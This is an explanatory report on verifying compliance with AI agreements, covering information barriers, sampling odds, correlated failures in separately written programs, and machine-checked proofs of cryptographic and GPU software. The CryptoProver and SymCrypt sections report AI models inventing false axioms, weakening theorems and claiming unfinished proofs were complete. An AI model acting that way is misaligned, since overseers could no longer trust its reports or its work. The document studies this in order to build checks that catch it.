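His doubts come partly from nuclear arms control. An inspector may want to confirm that an object is a warhead, but the radiation it gives off reveals secrets about its design. An information barrier is a computer that analyses the radiation measurements and shows the inspector only a yes or a no. Cankaya gives CIVET and TRIS as examples. CIVET runs software that both sides developed together, on simple hardware that both can inspect. TRIS uses custom hardware that performs one operation on a simplified radiation measurement.

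Like a warhead barrier, the closed environment for AI takes in secret data and releases a short verdict. But a warhead barrier makes one fixed kind of measurement, while the closed environment has to re-run very large models and screen their output with programs that change whenever the rules do.

Cankaya writes that even for warheads, three decades of research have not produced electronics that both sides trust, apart from extremely simple chips. He quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". Researchers have shown, for example, that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, which leaves the circuit layout the same and would be hard to detect even with an electron microscope.

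CIVET gives both sides one computer to inspect, whereas Cankaya has each side bring its own, so that both need to inspect only simple physical parts, such as splitters made of fused glass fibre. A bug that everyone overlooks in a joint program affects all parties, but if the programs are separate, each party can vouch only for its own.

The system's guarantees depend on the three computers to different degrees. The prover's computer protects the prover's secrets, because it would reject any output containing more than the verdict. It offers little protection against false claims, since a cheating government is unlikely to let its own computer expose it. The verifier's and third party's computers provide that protection. The third party's computer helps against bugs only if its program fails in different cases from the verifier's.

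### What a random sample can show

Cankaya calculates the chance of catching a false record as follows. If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of the records are false, the probability that 300 checks all miss them is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the verifier detects the cheating with probability 95.1%. If only 0.1% are false, 300 checks detect it 26% of the time, and the verifier needs 3,000 checks to reach 95%.

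The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so even a very large data centre needs only a modest number of checks. Cankaya gives the example of 200,000 AI chips that answer 17 billion requests a day. At the speed of zkLLM, the 2024 proof system, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 zero-knowledge proofs a day for a 13-billion-parameter model. If every proof passes, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules, but that could still be almost 5 million requests a day. Whether hidden work on that scale would matter depends on what it was for, and Cankaya leaves the question open.

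The formula assumes that every check finds a flaw if there is one. The table shows what happens without that assumption when 1% of the records are false. The 1 in 10 chance of a shared bug is an invented figure.

| Quality of the checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Each check finds every flaw | 95.1% | Over 99.99% |
| Each check independently misses half the flaws | 77.8% | Over 99.99% |
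| 1 in 10 chance that one bug hides the flaw from every check | 85.6% | 90.0% |

Running more checks makes up for misses that are independent. If each check misses a flaw half the time, 600 checks do about as well as 300 perfect ones. But if a bug makes every check miss the same flaw, running more of them doesn't help.

Cankaya would replace the closed environment with zero-knowledge proofs if they come to require little enough computation, so that the verifier's machines would never handle the prover's data. This would remove much of the risk of leaks, but not the problem of shared bugs. If the program that checks the proofs leaves a value out of its hash, as several such programs have, a forger could make it accept every false proof.

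Stored records offer some protection, because a government that cheats today risks being caught when corrected programs re-examine the records later. They don't help if a bug in the tap left traffic unhashed, because that traffic has no record to re-examine.

### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Using several computers reduces the risk of shared bugs if programmers who work separately make different mistakes. If their programs fail independently, two that each fail on one input in 1,000 would fail together on only one in a million. Engineers call this approach N-version programming and were already using it in safety-critical systems in the 1980s. Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

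Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every program first had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a carefully tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

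About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always with rounded numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the two possible arrangements. Programmers at both universities made these mistakes, and Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame for either.

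Supporters of N-version programming, above all Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, and his former students, objected that the student programmers had not followed a rigorous development process, that the problem was too small and that 200 tests were too few. In their own study, they removed 82 faults from six programs before accepting them, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

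In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that this study counted faults but did not test whether failures were independent. Programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. They also pointed out that the Los Angeles specification was 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. Their strongest evidence was a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which also rejected independence. John Kelly, one of the critics, had taken part in it.

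Several versions were still much better than one. In the 1986 experiment, groups of three programs that voted failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for an average single program. If the failures had been independent, the groups would have failed on about one in a million. Knight and Leveson concluded only that calculations assuming independence can be far too optimistic. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment could justify that assumption for software that must almost never fail.

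AI coding agents can now write many versions of a program cheaply, so a government might use them to produce its checking programs. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems running 23 models and obtained 48 programs in Python, Rust and Pascal that passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance. Changing the programming language often made no difference. In 81 of the 146 cross-language pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

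Many of the agents made the same geometry mistake. Their programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but they used the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest one that contains them. Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed. But a single very poor program, which voting easily overruled, accounted for more than half of individual failures. The worst groups still failed 419 times because at least two members shared a mistake.

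Cankaya's system requires all the computers to agree, whereas these experiments took a majority vote. One faulty program can therefore block a verdict, but it cannot produce a wrong one unless the other computers belong to parties that would go along with it. Both experiments also used random inputs, while under a treaty the prover produces the records that the verifier checks. Cankaya notes that an attacker could secretly rehearse on a copy of the equipment, so a shared bug could do more harm than its rarity on random inputs suggests.

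He asks for computers with independently sourced parts and little common code. The experiments suggest that this is worthwhile but not enough, because people working independently, and AI agents too, make mistakes on the same hard parts of a specification. Knight and Leveson recommended following hardware engineers, who study how parts fail together and then deliberately change the designs. The parties could also compare their programs' results before the treaty takes effect and resolve every disagreement, as researchers did with TLS libraries.

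### Evidence that does not depend on the same code

Other kinds of evidence can help when programs share a weakness. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, including network taps.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips' own logs of their activity | Untrusted suppliers and unsolved technical problems |
| Network taps | Data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
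| Analog sensors | Measurements such as power use, compared with the declared work | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Depends on how well people can lie |
| Intelligence agencies | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | Hard for third parties to confirm |

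They call the layers largely independent and argue that each could verify compliance if fully developed. The technical layers may be less independent than they look, because network taps and analog sensors both need trusted computers to analyse what they record. If those computers ran the same re-execution software, one bug could weaken both layers. An engineer's report of a secret training run would not depend on that software.

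Baker and colleagues expect that the three technical layers could be circumvented until research advances substantially. The three layers that rely on people need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work.

These layers also cover work that sampling would miss. A hidden data centre has no taps, so its work would never enter the sample. Baker and colleagues therefore treat checking declared work and finding undeclared work as separate tasks. To find undeclared work inside a monitored data centre, Cankaya would compare the recorded work with what the chips could have done in that time. He would also sometimes have the prover fill its chips' memory with random data and answer timed questions about it, to show that the memory had no room for anything else.

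### When a check fails

In the 1980s, Swedish State Railways used two separately written programs to control signals around Gothenburg. If the programs disagreed, the signals turned red, which was inconvenient but safe. A treaty has no similarly safe default, because a failed or blocked check may itself look like evidence of cheating.

A mismatch may come from a deliberate violation, a bug in the checking software or a hardware fault, such as a cosmic ray flipping a bit in memory. Cankaya calls the difficulty of telling these apart the attribution problem. If governments routinely excuse mismatches as malfunctions, a cheater can use the same excuse, but if they treat every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical evidence.

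The number of mismatches can help investigators rule out random hardware faults as the cause. Suppose the verifier makes 10,000 checks a day and random faults spoil one honest check in 100,000, which produces about 37 false alarms a year. If 0.1% of the records were false, there would be about 10 mismatches every day, far too many for random faults. But a bug or an unrecorded software update could easily cause that many, so the count alone can't distinguish an honest mistake from cheating.

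Repeating a check would reveal a temporary fault in the checking equipment, but it would not explain a fault in the prover's chips during the original run, because nobody can repeat that run exactly. Investigators would need other records for that, such as the repair records that explain why some of NVIDIA's legitimate chips failed attestation.

Attribution also affects deterrence. Cankaya borrows an argument from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell about an opponent that wants to cheat unnoticed. Such an opponent will not cheat if the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty for being caught, exceeds the expected gain. But a mismatch that the cheater can blame on a malfunction brings very little penalty. If the sample detects a violation with probability 95.1% and only one investigation in five reaches a firm conclusion, the chance of being caught is about 19%. Taking more samples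 could raise that to at most 20%, while better investigations could raise it much further.

He recommends testing the system in advance to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. The parties would also agree on a procedure that reveals more information in stages until it is clear whether the cause was an error or bad intent. He has not designed this procedure and asks experts on nuclear, chemical and biological inspections for advice.

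Baker and colleagues point to the nuclear non-proliferation practice of presuming a violation when a state refuses to cooperate. An agreement can also make the refusal itself a breach of procedure, so that the verifier does not have to prove what the state was hiding. Such a rule could cover a prover that fails to produce the data behind a hash. Mismatched results would be harder to handle this way, because an honest prover can cause them by accident or may not have caused them at all.

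Failed checks can also leak information. A dishonest verifier could deliberately make its computer return a mismatched result, then learn one bit about the data from whether the check produces a verdict. Such bits can add up quickly, as they do in padding oracle attacks. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on how many faults they will tolerate. Investigations also put the prover's secrets at risk, because each stage reveals more. An honest prover might have to disclose confidential data only because the verifier's software had a bug.

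## Software with machine-checked proofs: what has been proved and at what cost

Programmers can rule out many bugs in checking software by proving that the code is correct. Formal verification starts with a specification, which defines in a mathematical language what the program must do. Someone then writes a proof that the code meets the specification on every possible input, and a proof checker accepts or rejects the proof.

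In proof assistants such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly called Coq), a person or an AI model supplies the proof, and a small core program checks every step. Tools such as F⋆ and Verus pass most steps to an automatic logic solver, usually Z3, which saves work but adds the solver to the trusted computing base.

### A proof for a safe copy

A simplified version of the heartbeat reply behind Heartbleed shows how such a proof works. A server receives a message of *n* bytes, numbered from 0, with a stated length *L*, and should send back the first *L* bytes.

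1. If *L* > *n*, stop and send nothing.
2. Otherwise, set *i* to 0.
3. While *i* < *L*, copy byte *i* of the message to the reply and add 1 to *i*.

The specification makes three demands, for every message and every *L*:

- The program reads only bytes 0 to *n* − 1.
- If *L* ≤ *n*, the reply is exactly the first *L* bytes of the message.
- If *L* > *n*, the reply is empty.

If *L* > *n*, the program stops at line 1 without reading anything, so it meets the specification. Otherwise the proof relies on a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches line 3. Here the invariant is that *i* is at most *L* and the reply contains the first *i* bytes of the message. This is true at the start, when *i* is 0 and the reply is empty. If it is true and *i* < *L*, then *i* < *n*, because *L* ≤ *n*. The program therefore reads a byte inside the message, and the reply now contains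 the first *i* + 1 bytes. Since *i* grows by 1 each time, the loop ends when *i* = *L*, with exactly the first *L* bytes in the reply.

Without line 1, the proof fails because the checker requires a proof that *i* < *n* before each read, and the program guarantees only that *i* < *L*. With a 3-byte message and a stated length of 65,535, the fourth read is outside the message. The programmer learns of this error from the failed proof, even if nobody thinks of sending a false length.

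The second requirement is also needed, because a program that never replied would satisfy the other two. The proof also assumes that the compiler translates the three lines correctly.

### TLS and its cryptography

The largest effort to apply this method to internet security began with miTLS, a joint project of Microsoft and the French research institute Inria. The project proved, for a running TLS program and not just the protocol's design, that an attacker who controls the network cannot read or alter the data, provided the underlying cryptography is secure and the keys remain secret. The first miTLS supported TLS up to version 1.2. It was a reference implementation, written in a high-level language and not meant for everyday use.

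In 2016 Microsoft Research, Inria and Carnegie Mellon University started Project Everest to build verified software fast enough to replace existing code. *Project Everest* (Brzuska, Fromherz and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team verified TLS's record layer, which encrypts and authenticates data after the handshake. For the TLS 1.3 handshake, the team wrote working code and a detailed security proof on paper, but never completed a machine-checked proof linking the two. The state machine bugs that Beurdouche and colleagues found in other libraries were all in handshake code. Other researchers have since proved the security of Bert13, a TLS 1.3 program written in Rust, a language designed to prevent most memory errors.

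Everest's cryptographic library, HACL⋆, has been more widely adopted. For each algorithm, its proofs state that:

- the code never reads or writes outside its own memory
- the output is what the mathematical specification of the algorithm requires
- secret data does not affect which instructions run or which memory addresses the code uses

The last property rules out many timing leaks, including the kind Lucky Thirteen exploited. HACL⋆ enforces it by marking numbers as secret or public, and the checker rejects any code that branches on a secret number or uses one as a table index. The proofs do not cover leaks through power use or other physical effects.

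EverCrypt combines HACL⋆ with verified assembly code and automatically picks the fastest version for the processor. The choice is safe because every version of an algorithm provably computes the same function. Outside users have not asked for this feature, since most already had their own code for choosing a version.

Firefox uses about 17 algorithms from HACL⋆, Python uses HACL⋆ hash functions, and the Linux kernel includes Everest code for WireGuard, a system for private connections. Brzuska and colleagues attribute this adoption partly to the code's speed and partly to the team supplying readable C that users could maintain without its help. Users could also adopt one algorithm at a time.

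Another Everest tool, EverParse, generates code for reading messages from untrusted sources, the part of a program where Heartbleed occurred. A programmer describes a message format, and EverParse produces C code with a proof that it reads the format correctly and never reads outside the message. Since 2021 this code has checked the headers of every message passing through the virtual networks of Microsoft's Azure cloud. About 5,000 lines of descriptions produced 30,000 lines of C, which had run for five years without incident.

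Fiat-Crypto's proof is narrower, covering elliptic-curve arithmetic but not the signature or key-exchange protocol that uses it. According to *The Last Mile* (2019), Fiat-Crypto generates C code for this arithmetic from descriptions written in Coq, and the code can be as fast as the best unverified C. The proof shows that operations such as multiplication modulo a large prime give the right answer for every permitted input. Google's cryptographic library, BoringSSL, includes Fiat-Crypto code.

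### A compiler and an operating system kernel

Verified C code still needs a compiler to translate it and an operating system to run it. Xavier Leroy and colleagues wrote CompCert, a C compiler, and proved in Coq that the machine code it produces does only what the C program allows, as long as the program has no undefined behaviour, the C standard's term for operations with no defined effect. Reading past the end of a message is one of these, so compiling OpenSSL with CompCert would not have prevented Heartbleed. CompCert is commercially available, and its users include a maker of control software for emergency generators at nuclear power plants.

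The seL4 kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs may use which parts of memory. Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed its main proof in 2009, using Isabelle. It shows that the kernel's C code can do only what its abstract specification permits. The kernel therefore cannot crash or overrun its own memory, provided that the compiler, the hardware, the startup code and about 600 lines of assembly are correct, as the original proof assumed. Later proofs extended the guarantee to the machine code on some processors, where the compiler no longer has to be assumed correct, and showed that the kernel keeps programs isolated from one another. seL4 ran on an unmanned Boeing helicopter in a US military research programme.

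*QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, cites a famous 1977 critique that argued program verification was "bound to fail" because nobody would read and discuss its proofs the way mathematicians read and discuss theirs. Leroy spent years on CompCert with little precedent to suggest it would work.

### Evidence from random testing

CompCert later underwent an unusually direct test of whether such proofs make software more reliable. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues published results from differential testing of compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs.

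Over three years, Csmith found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, in every compiler the team tried, including the widely used GCC and LLVM. In CompCert, it found errors only in the unproved parts. Even after about six years of processor time, it found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's optimisation stages, where the other compilers had many.

One test ran the same random programs through verified and unverified compilers and found a large difference between them, though it cannot prove that the verified parts have no errors. It also showed that testers should look for errors at the boundary of the proof.

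### What the proofs cost

The table compares the size of the code with the size of the proofs. The languages differ, so the line counts are only a rough guide.

| Project | Verified code | Specifications and proofs | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert (2009) | The compiler, written in Coq | 42,000 lines, including the compiler | About 3 person-years |
| seL4 (2009) | 8,700 lines of C | About 200,000 lines | About 20 person-years |
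| HACL⋆ (2025) | 101,000 lines of C | 212,000 lines | Part of a project that began with 25 people |
| SymCrypt in Rust (2026) | 16,700 lines of Rust | 237,000 lines | A few dollars of AI use per line of Rust |

Some small pieces of code took a long time to verify. One member of the Everest team needed more than six months to verify a library for doubly linked lists, a textbook data structure in which each item points to its neighbours. Maintenance was also slow, and the team needed nearly a year to move HACL⋆ to a newer version of F⋆.

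One way to save effort is to prove weaker properties of more code. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) describes a public campaign to verify the code that comes with Rust, about 34,000 functions. An automatic tool proved 11,970 of them free of certain errors, including reads outside the permitted memory. Only 989 functions, most of them verified by hand, have been proved to meet a written contract that specifies what callers must supply and what they get back. The campaign found no new memory vulnerabilities, which suggests that Rust's existing tests were already good at catching them.

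Another way is to prove a great deal about a small core. In *The Secrets Must Not Flow*, Arquint, Kishor and colleagues (2025) studied an Amazon program of more than 100,000 lines, of which about 1% implements a security protocol. They verified that part by hand in under three person-months. That proof alone would not be enough, because unrelated code in the same program could write a key to a log file. Heartbleed similarly leaked keys through code outside the handshake. So they ran automatic analyses over the whole program to show that secrets from the core do not reach any other output and that the rest of the code calls the core correctly.

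### CryptoProver

AI models have made the proofs themselves much cheaper. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) presents CryptoProver, which verified curve25519-dalek, the elliptic-curve library in the messaging app Signal, without changing its code. This took 11.4 hours and $466.99 of AI use. The first verification of the library took three people five months.

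The two efforts are not directly comparable. CryptoProver started with contracts for the public functions and some arithmetic facts, and people chose the order in which it worked on the modules. The model, Claude Fable 5, wrote the rest of the proof, including 196 proof functions, and Verus accepted the whole library. The result depends on Verus, Z3, the supplied contracts and 48 axioms (statements the checker accepts without proof). It establishes only that the code computes correct answers, and does not cover timing leaks or the security of the cryptography.

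An earlier version of CryptoProver showed why the list of axioms matters. The model had instructions not to invent any, but nothing enforced the rule. It reported that it had finished 97.1% of the proofs. An audit found that 11 of them rested on axioms the model had invented, ten of which were false. One was that any string of bytes is the correct encoding of any point on the curve. Five more proofs had made proofs elsewhere in the library fail.

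Sun and colleagues then replaced the instructions with automatic checks that reject new axioms, weakened specifications and changes that break other modules. Starting over on the 11 properties, the same model proved corrected versions of all of them for $45. For comparison, they gave Claude Fable 5 the full task without CryptoProver's tools and checks. That run cost $1,117, and the model reported that the work was finished when seven errors remained.

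CryptoProver also verified a Rust version of ChaCha20, a widely used cipher, in 15 minutes for $4.14. That proof covers only the portable code, not the faster versions for particular processors.

### Microsoft's SymCrypt

SymCrypt is the main cryptographic library of Windows and Azure Linux, and Microsoft is moving it from C to Rust. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, September 2026) reports proofs for several SymCrypt algorithms. The tool Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean, and AI agents prove that the translation meets the specification. The proofs show that the code gives the right output and never stops with an error when called as intended. The project covers SHA-3, a family of hash functions, and ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on keys that should withstand quantum computers. Several other algorithms are experimental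 and not yet part of SymCrypt.

Early in the project, verifying one part of ML-KEM took about six months. By the end, an agent could specify, write and verify a whole new algorithm in about a week, with a few days of human review.

The work uncovered a bug in SymCrypt's code for SHAKE, a hash function in the SHA-3 family that can deliver its output in several pieces. SymCrypt handles the output in 8-byte words. If one request ended partway through a word, the code began the next request by writing the rest of that word, but then wrote the following words at the start of the output instead of after those bytes, so some of the output was wrong. A single request for all the output never triggered the bug, but ML-KEM makes several requests. The agent could not complete the proof for this case, so it drafted a bug report and proposed a one-line fix. SymCrypt's developers had found the same bug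 independently through differential testing.

Another bug was in the reference Rust code for FrodoKEM, an alternative to ML-KEM. A function that checks whether two lists of numbers are equal shifted a number by 8 bits instead of 16, so for some unequal lists it did not return the value that means "different". The theorem for this function is three lines long, and Lean proved it automatically once the team had corrected the shift.

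Ho and colleagues still have to trust the Rust compiler, Aeneas and a companion tool, Lean's core program, and their models of processor instructions. They tested most of these models against real processors, but took 11 instructions as axioms. Their proofs do not cover side channels, which SymCrypt's developers look for with separate tests of the compiled program.

They also have to trust the specifications, about 2,800 lines of Lean that follow the published standards as closely as possible so that a reviewer can compare them. Reviewers also read the final theorem for each public function. They can skip the proofs, which make up most of the 237,000 lines, because Lean checks them. Models sometimes tried to weaken a theorem or add an unsound assumption, so Ho and colleagues consider human review of the theorem statements essential.

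### Programs that run on graphics chips

The software that runs AI models has much weaker guarantees than these cryptographic libraries, although research on it sped up in 2026. Basic calculations such as matrix multiplication run in GPU kernels, which are programs that thousands of threads execute at once on a graphics chip. These are unrelated to operating system kernels like seL4.

Earlier tools were deliberately less ambitious. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that GPUVerify, developed at Imperial College London and Microsoft, was designed mainly to rule out data races, in which two threads use the same memory without coordinating and at least one of them writes to it. It was not meant to prove that a kernel computes the right result. This narrower goal made it possible to automate most of the work.

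*SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam and colleagues, 2026) also checks that a kernel computes the same result as a reference program. It verified 105 of the 189 kernel configurations tried, which came from 12 libraries and compilers, and flagged 64 for possible errors. The findings led to fixes in several projects, including vLLM, the serving program that Karvonen and colleagues used as their reference. The typical problem was a missing wait, which can let one part of a program read a result before another has finished writing it. Such a kernel usually works but occasionally gives a wrong answer, which a verifier re-running the computation could mistake for a false claim.

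Each SentryWard proof covers one fixed input size. Koska, Koska and Koska (*Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness*, 2026) avoid this limit by writing proofs in Lean. They verified kernels for matrix multiplication, attention and a small mixture-of-experts layer. The kernels contain 454 instructions and needed 34,034 lines of proof, or about 75 lines per instruction. The researchers wrote the instructions by hand because compiler output is harder to reason about. The proofs assume that NVIDIA's assembler, which turns these instructions into the chip's own code, and the chip itself work correctly.

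Both groups treat the numbers in a kernel as real numbers, without rounding. This makes the proofs manageable, but re-execution depends on the rounding they leave out. Without rounding, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 is 100.8 in any order, so either method would accept two kernels as equivalent even if they add in different orders and round to different results. Cankaya's exact replay needs a theorem about the rounded results, which neither method provides. Koska and colleagues mention a system by Browne, Lee and Salvi that keeps 32-bit rounded arithmetic but leaves functions such as exponentials undefined.

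Tests are a poor substitute for proofs, especially now that AI models write many kernels. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) cites a study in which generated kernels passed a benchmark's correctness tests but failed on a wider range of inputs.

### Compilers, drivers and proof checkers

Machine-learning compilers turn a model into kernels and decide how to divide the work. They have no theorem like CompCert's for the whole translation, but researchers have verified separate steps. *TensorRight* (2025) automatically checks rewrites, in which a compiler replaces a group of operations with an equivalent one. *Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (2026) deals with the step from the compiler to the chip. Neither would necessarily have caught the compiler bug that disrupted Claude Haiku 3.5 in 2025.

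No comparable proof seems to exist for a graphics driver, the software the operating system uses to control the chip, even though every result in a re-execution check passes through one.

Programs that check zero-knowledge proofs look like better candidates for verification than the software that runs a model. They are much smaller and consist largely of hashing and modular arithmetic, which HACL⋆, Fiat-Crypto and SymCrypt show how to verify. But so far, machine-checked proofs for these systems have mostly covered the mathematics, as with FlashProve, or parts of the circuits, as with Starknet, whose proofs did not cover the hashing step that went wrong.

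## Bugs found in formally verified software

A proof checker can accept a proof, and the finished program can still have bugs. People have found them in five places:

- the specification
- the assumptions about the processor, the operating system and the libraries
- the unproved code that carries data into and out of the proved part
- the proof tools, which may report success without checking anything
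- proofs that nobody has run on the current code

Specifications are a likely source of errors because people usually write them by hand. Cryptographic standards are mostly written in semi-formal English with formulas and pseudocode. *Formal Specifications for Certifiable Cryptography*, by Barbosa, Bhargavan and colleagues, describes this form as often unsuitable for verifying implementations. Someone therefore has to translate the standard into a formal specification first, and no tool can check the translation against the English. A specification can also guarantee too little or too much, as the lecture notes in MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* point out.

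### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for such bugs in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. These systems store copies of the same data on several computers and must keep them consistent when machines crash or messages are lost. Each came with a machine-checked proof that its servers follow a protocol for doing this. The team spent more than eight months reading and testing the code, partly with a tool that simulates difficult but permitted network and disk behaviour, such as duplicated messages and half-finished writes.

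"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems. Eleven were in the shim layer, the unproved code between the proved program and the operating system. Three were in the verification tools and two in the specifications. The study found none in the protocols, which the proofs covered.

Most of the shim bugs came from false assumptions about the outside world. Verdi's server was written as if one read from the network would always deliver a whole request, and it crashed when it got only part of one. It also erased its old snapshot of the data before the new one was on disk, so a crash in between lost data. Chapar's servers ran a protocol designed for a reliable network but sent their messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. Its developers replied that the guarantee holds if the network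 behaves as the proof assumes.

One of Verdi's crashes happened in code that Coq had generated from the proved program. If a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the server that was bringing it up to date ran out of stack memory, which the proof did not model.

The worst tool bug was in NuBuild, the program that ran IronFleet's proof checker on each file and read the output. If the prover crashed, NuBuild stopped reading before the crash message. Like Apple's signature check, it treated the absence of a reported error as success, so it marked the file as verified. IronFleet's package also included the wrong libraries for the prover, so the prover could not start. Together, these faults made IronFleet's tools approve any program, even one with a false assertion.

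The specification bugs did not harm the servers as written. IronFleet's server ignores repeated copies of a request, so a request to add 1 to a counter does not add 2 if the network delivers it twice. The specification did not require this, so the proof still passed after Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include this property, and they added a comment to the code to make this clear. In Chapar, an example program contained a check that could never fail, because it tested a condition the program had just established.

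Fonseca and colleagues then read a year of bug reports for four unverified systems in real use. Of the 555 bugs in their sample, 12 were in the protocols, and each system had at least one protocol bug. They warn against comparing the bug totals of the verified and unverified systems, since the unverified ones have many more features and users, and the team found the two sets of bugs by different methods. They attribute the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems to redundancy, because a proved component fails only if a matching mistake in the specification or the proof tool hides a mistake in the code.

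In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Faria (2017) objected that the count of 16 bugs is misleading without mentioning that none were protocol bugs. Jones (2017) replied that the fair comparison was with systems checked by other techniques, and asked which technique gives the most reliable software for the same resources, a question the study does not answer.

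### The first reports about libcrux

A 2026 dispute concerned libcrux, a Rust cryptographic library from the company Cryspen. It combines code from HACL⋆ with newer code, including ML-KEM, that Cryspen verifies with its own tools. An older catalogue entry, Lib.rs' *libcrux*, is headed "the formally verified crypto library".

In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys and signatures from the same input on two computers with Arm processors. Some processors have a built-in instruction for SHA-3, and for those that do not, the library used unproved substitute code, which passed the wrong values and corrupted the hashes. According to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026), Cryspen fixed the bug without announcing it, and the only security advisory came from an outside developer, Joe Birr-Pixton.

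Symbolic Software is an applied cryptography consultancy that sells security audits. In early February 2026, it sent Cryspen four fixes for libcrux and for hpke-rs, Cryspen's library for encrypting messages to a public key. It also published the flaws and later added a fifth.

| Flaw | Library | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Message counter restarts after about 4.3 billion messages | hpke-rs | Repeated counter values, which can expose messages |
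| No check for an all-zero shared secret | hpke-rs | An attacker's key can make the session keys predictable |
| Accepts a second form of each valid signature | libcrux | Confusion in systems that identify a signature by its exact bytes |
| Fixes five bits of a key's random seed | libcrux | 2²⁵¹ possible seeds instead of 2²⁵⁶ |
| Crashes on a malformed encrypted message | libcrux-psq | An attacker can stop the program |

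All five bugs were in unproved code. In the last, the proved decryption function correctly returned an error, but the calling code discarded it and halted the program. A programmer had disabled the proper error handling.

The flaws differ in seriousness. Symbolic Software accepts that 2²⁵¹ seeds are still far too many to guess. It complained that Cryspen rated the counter flaw only "medium", and the OSV database entry *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026) later scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or critical. However, the flaw appears only when a program performs more than 4.3 billion operations in one encryption session, which takes about 50 days at 1,000 a second. RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026), an advisory from a database of flaws in Rust software, lists version 0.6.0 as the fix. Another RustSec advisory shows that the missing zero check did not affect programs that used hpke-rs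 with libcrux.

Symbolic Software called the pattern "verification theater", meaning the use of formal methods to create an appearance of rigour.

### How Cryspen handled the reports

The two sides disagree about how the bug reports were handled as well as about the code. Symbolic Software writes in *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) that Cryspen closed the four fixes Symbolic Software had proposed, called its disclosures irresponsible, blocked its account, and then applied the same fixes without credit. It adds that Cryspen had publicly thanked other outsiders for similar reports.

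Publishing a flaw before users can install a repair puts them at some risk. In its *Security Policy*, Cryspen asks people to report vulnerabilities privately and warns that it will close proposals that ignore this. Cryspen's advisory of 12 February, reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), names Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software as the first to report two of the flaws but does not discuss who wrote the repairs.

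On the same day Karthikeyan Bhargavan, who helped create HACL⋆ and is now at Cryspen, published a general answer, *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He writes that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, and that users must also trust the compilers, the proof tools and the system libraries. He reports that over nine years of experience with HACL⋆, users found bugs mostly in the about 1,800 lines of unproved C support code that accompany 135,000 lines generated from proved code. The team also found errors in its own specifications twice.

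He acknowledged two of the libcrux bugs: the Arm fallback, which he had written himself, and the fault in the key seed. He did not mention hpke-rs, which had the most serious flaws. He also wrote, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code".

### Right code, wrong specification

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* reports two errors in the formal specification of ML-KEM and a false statement in one of the proofs.

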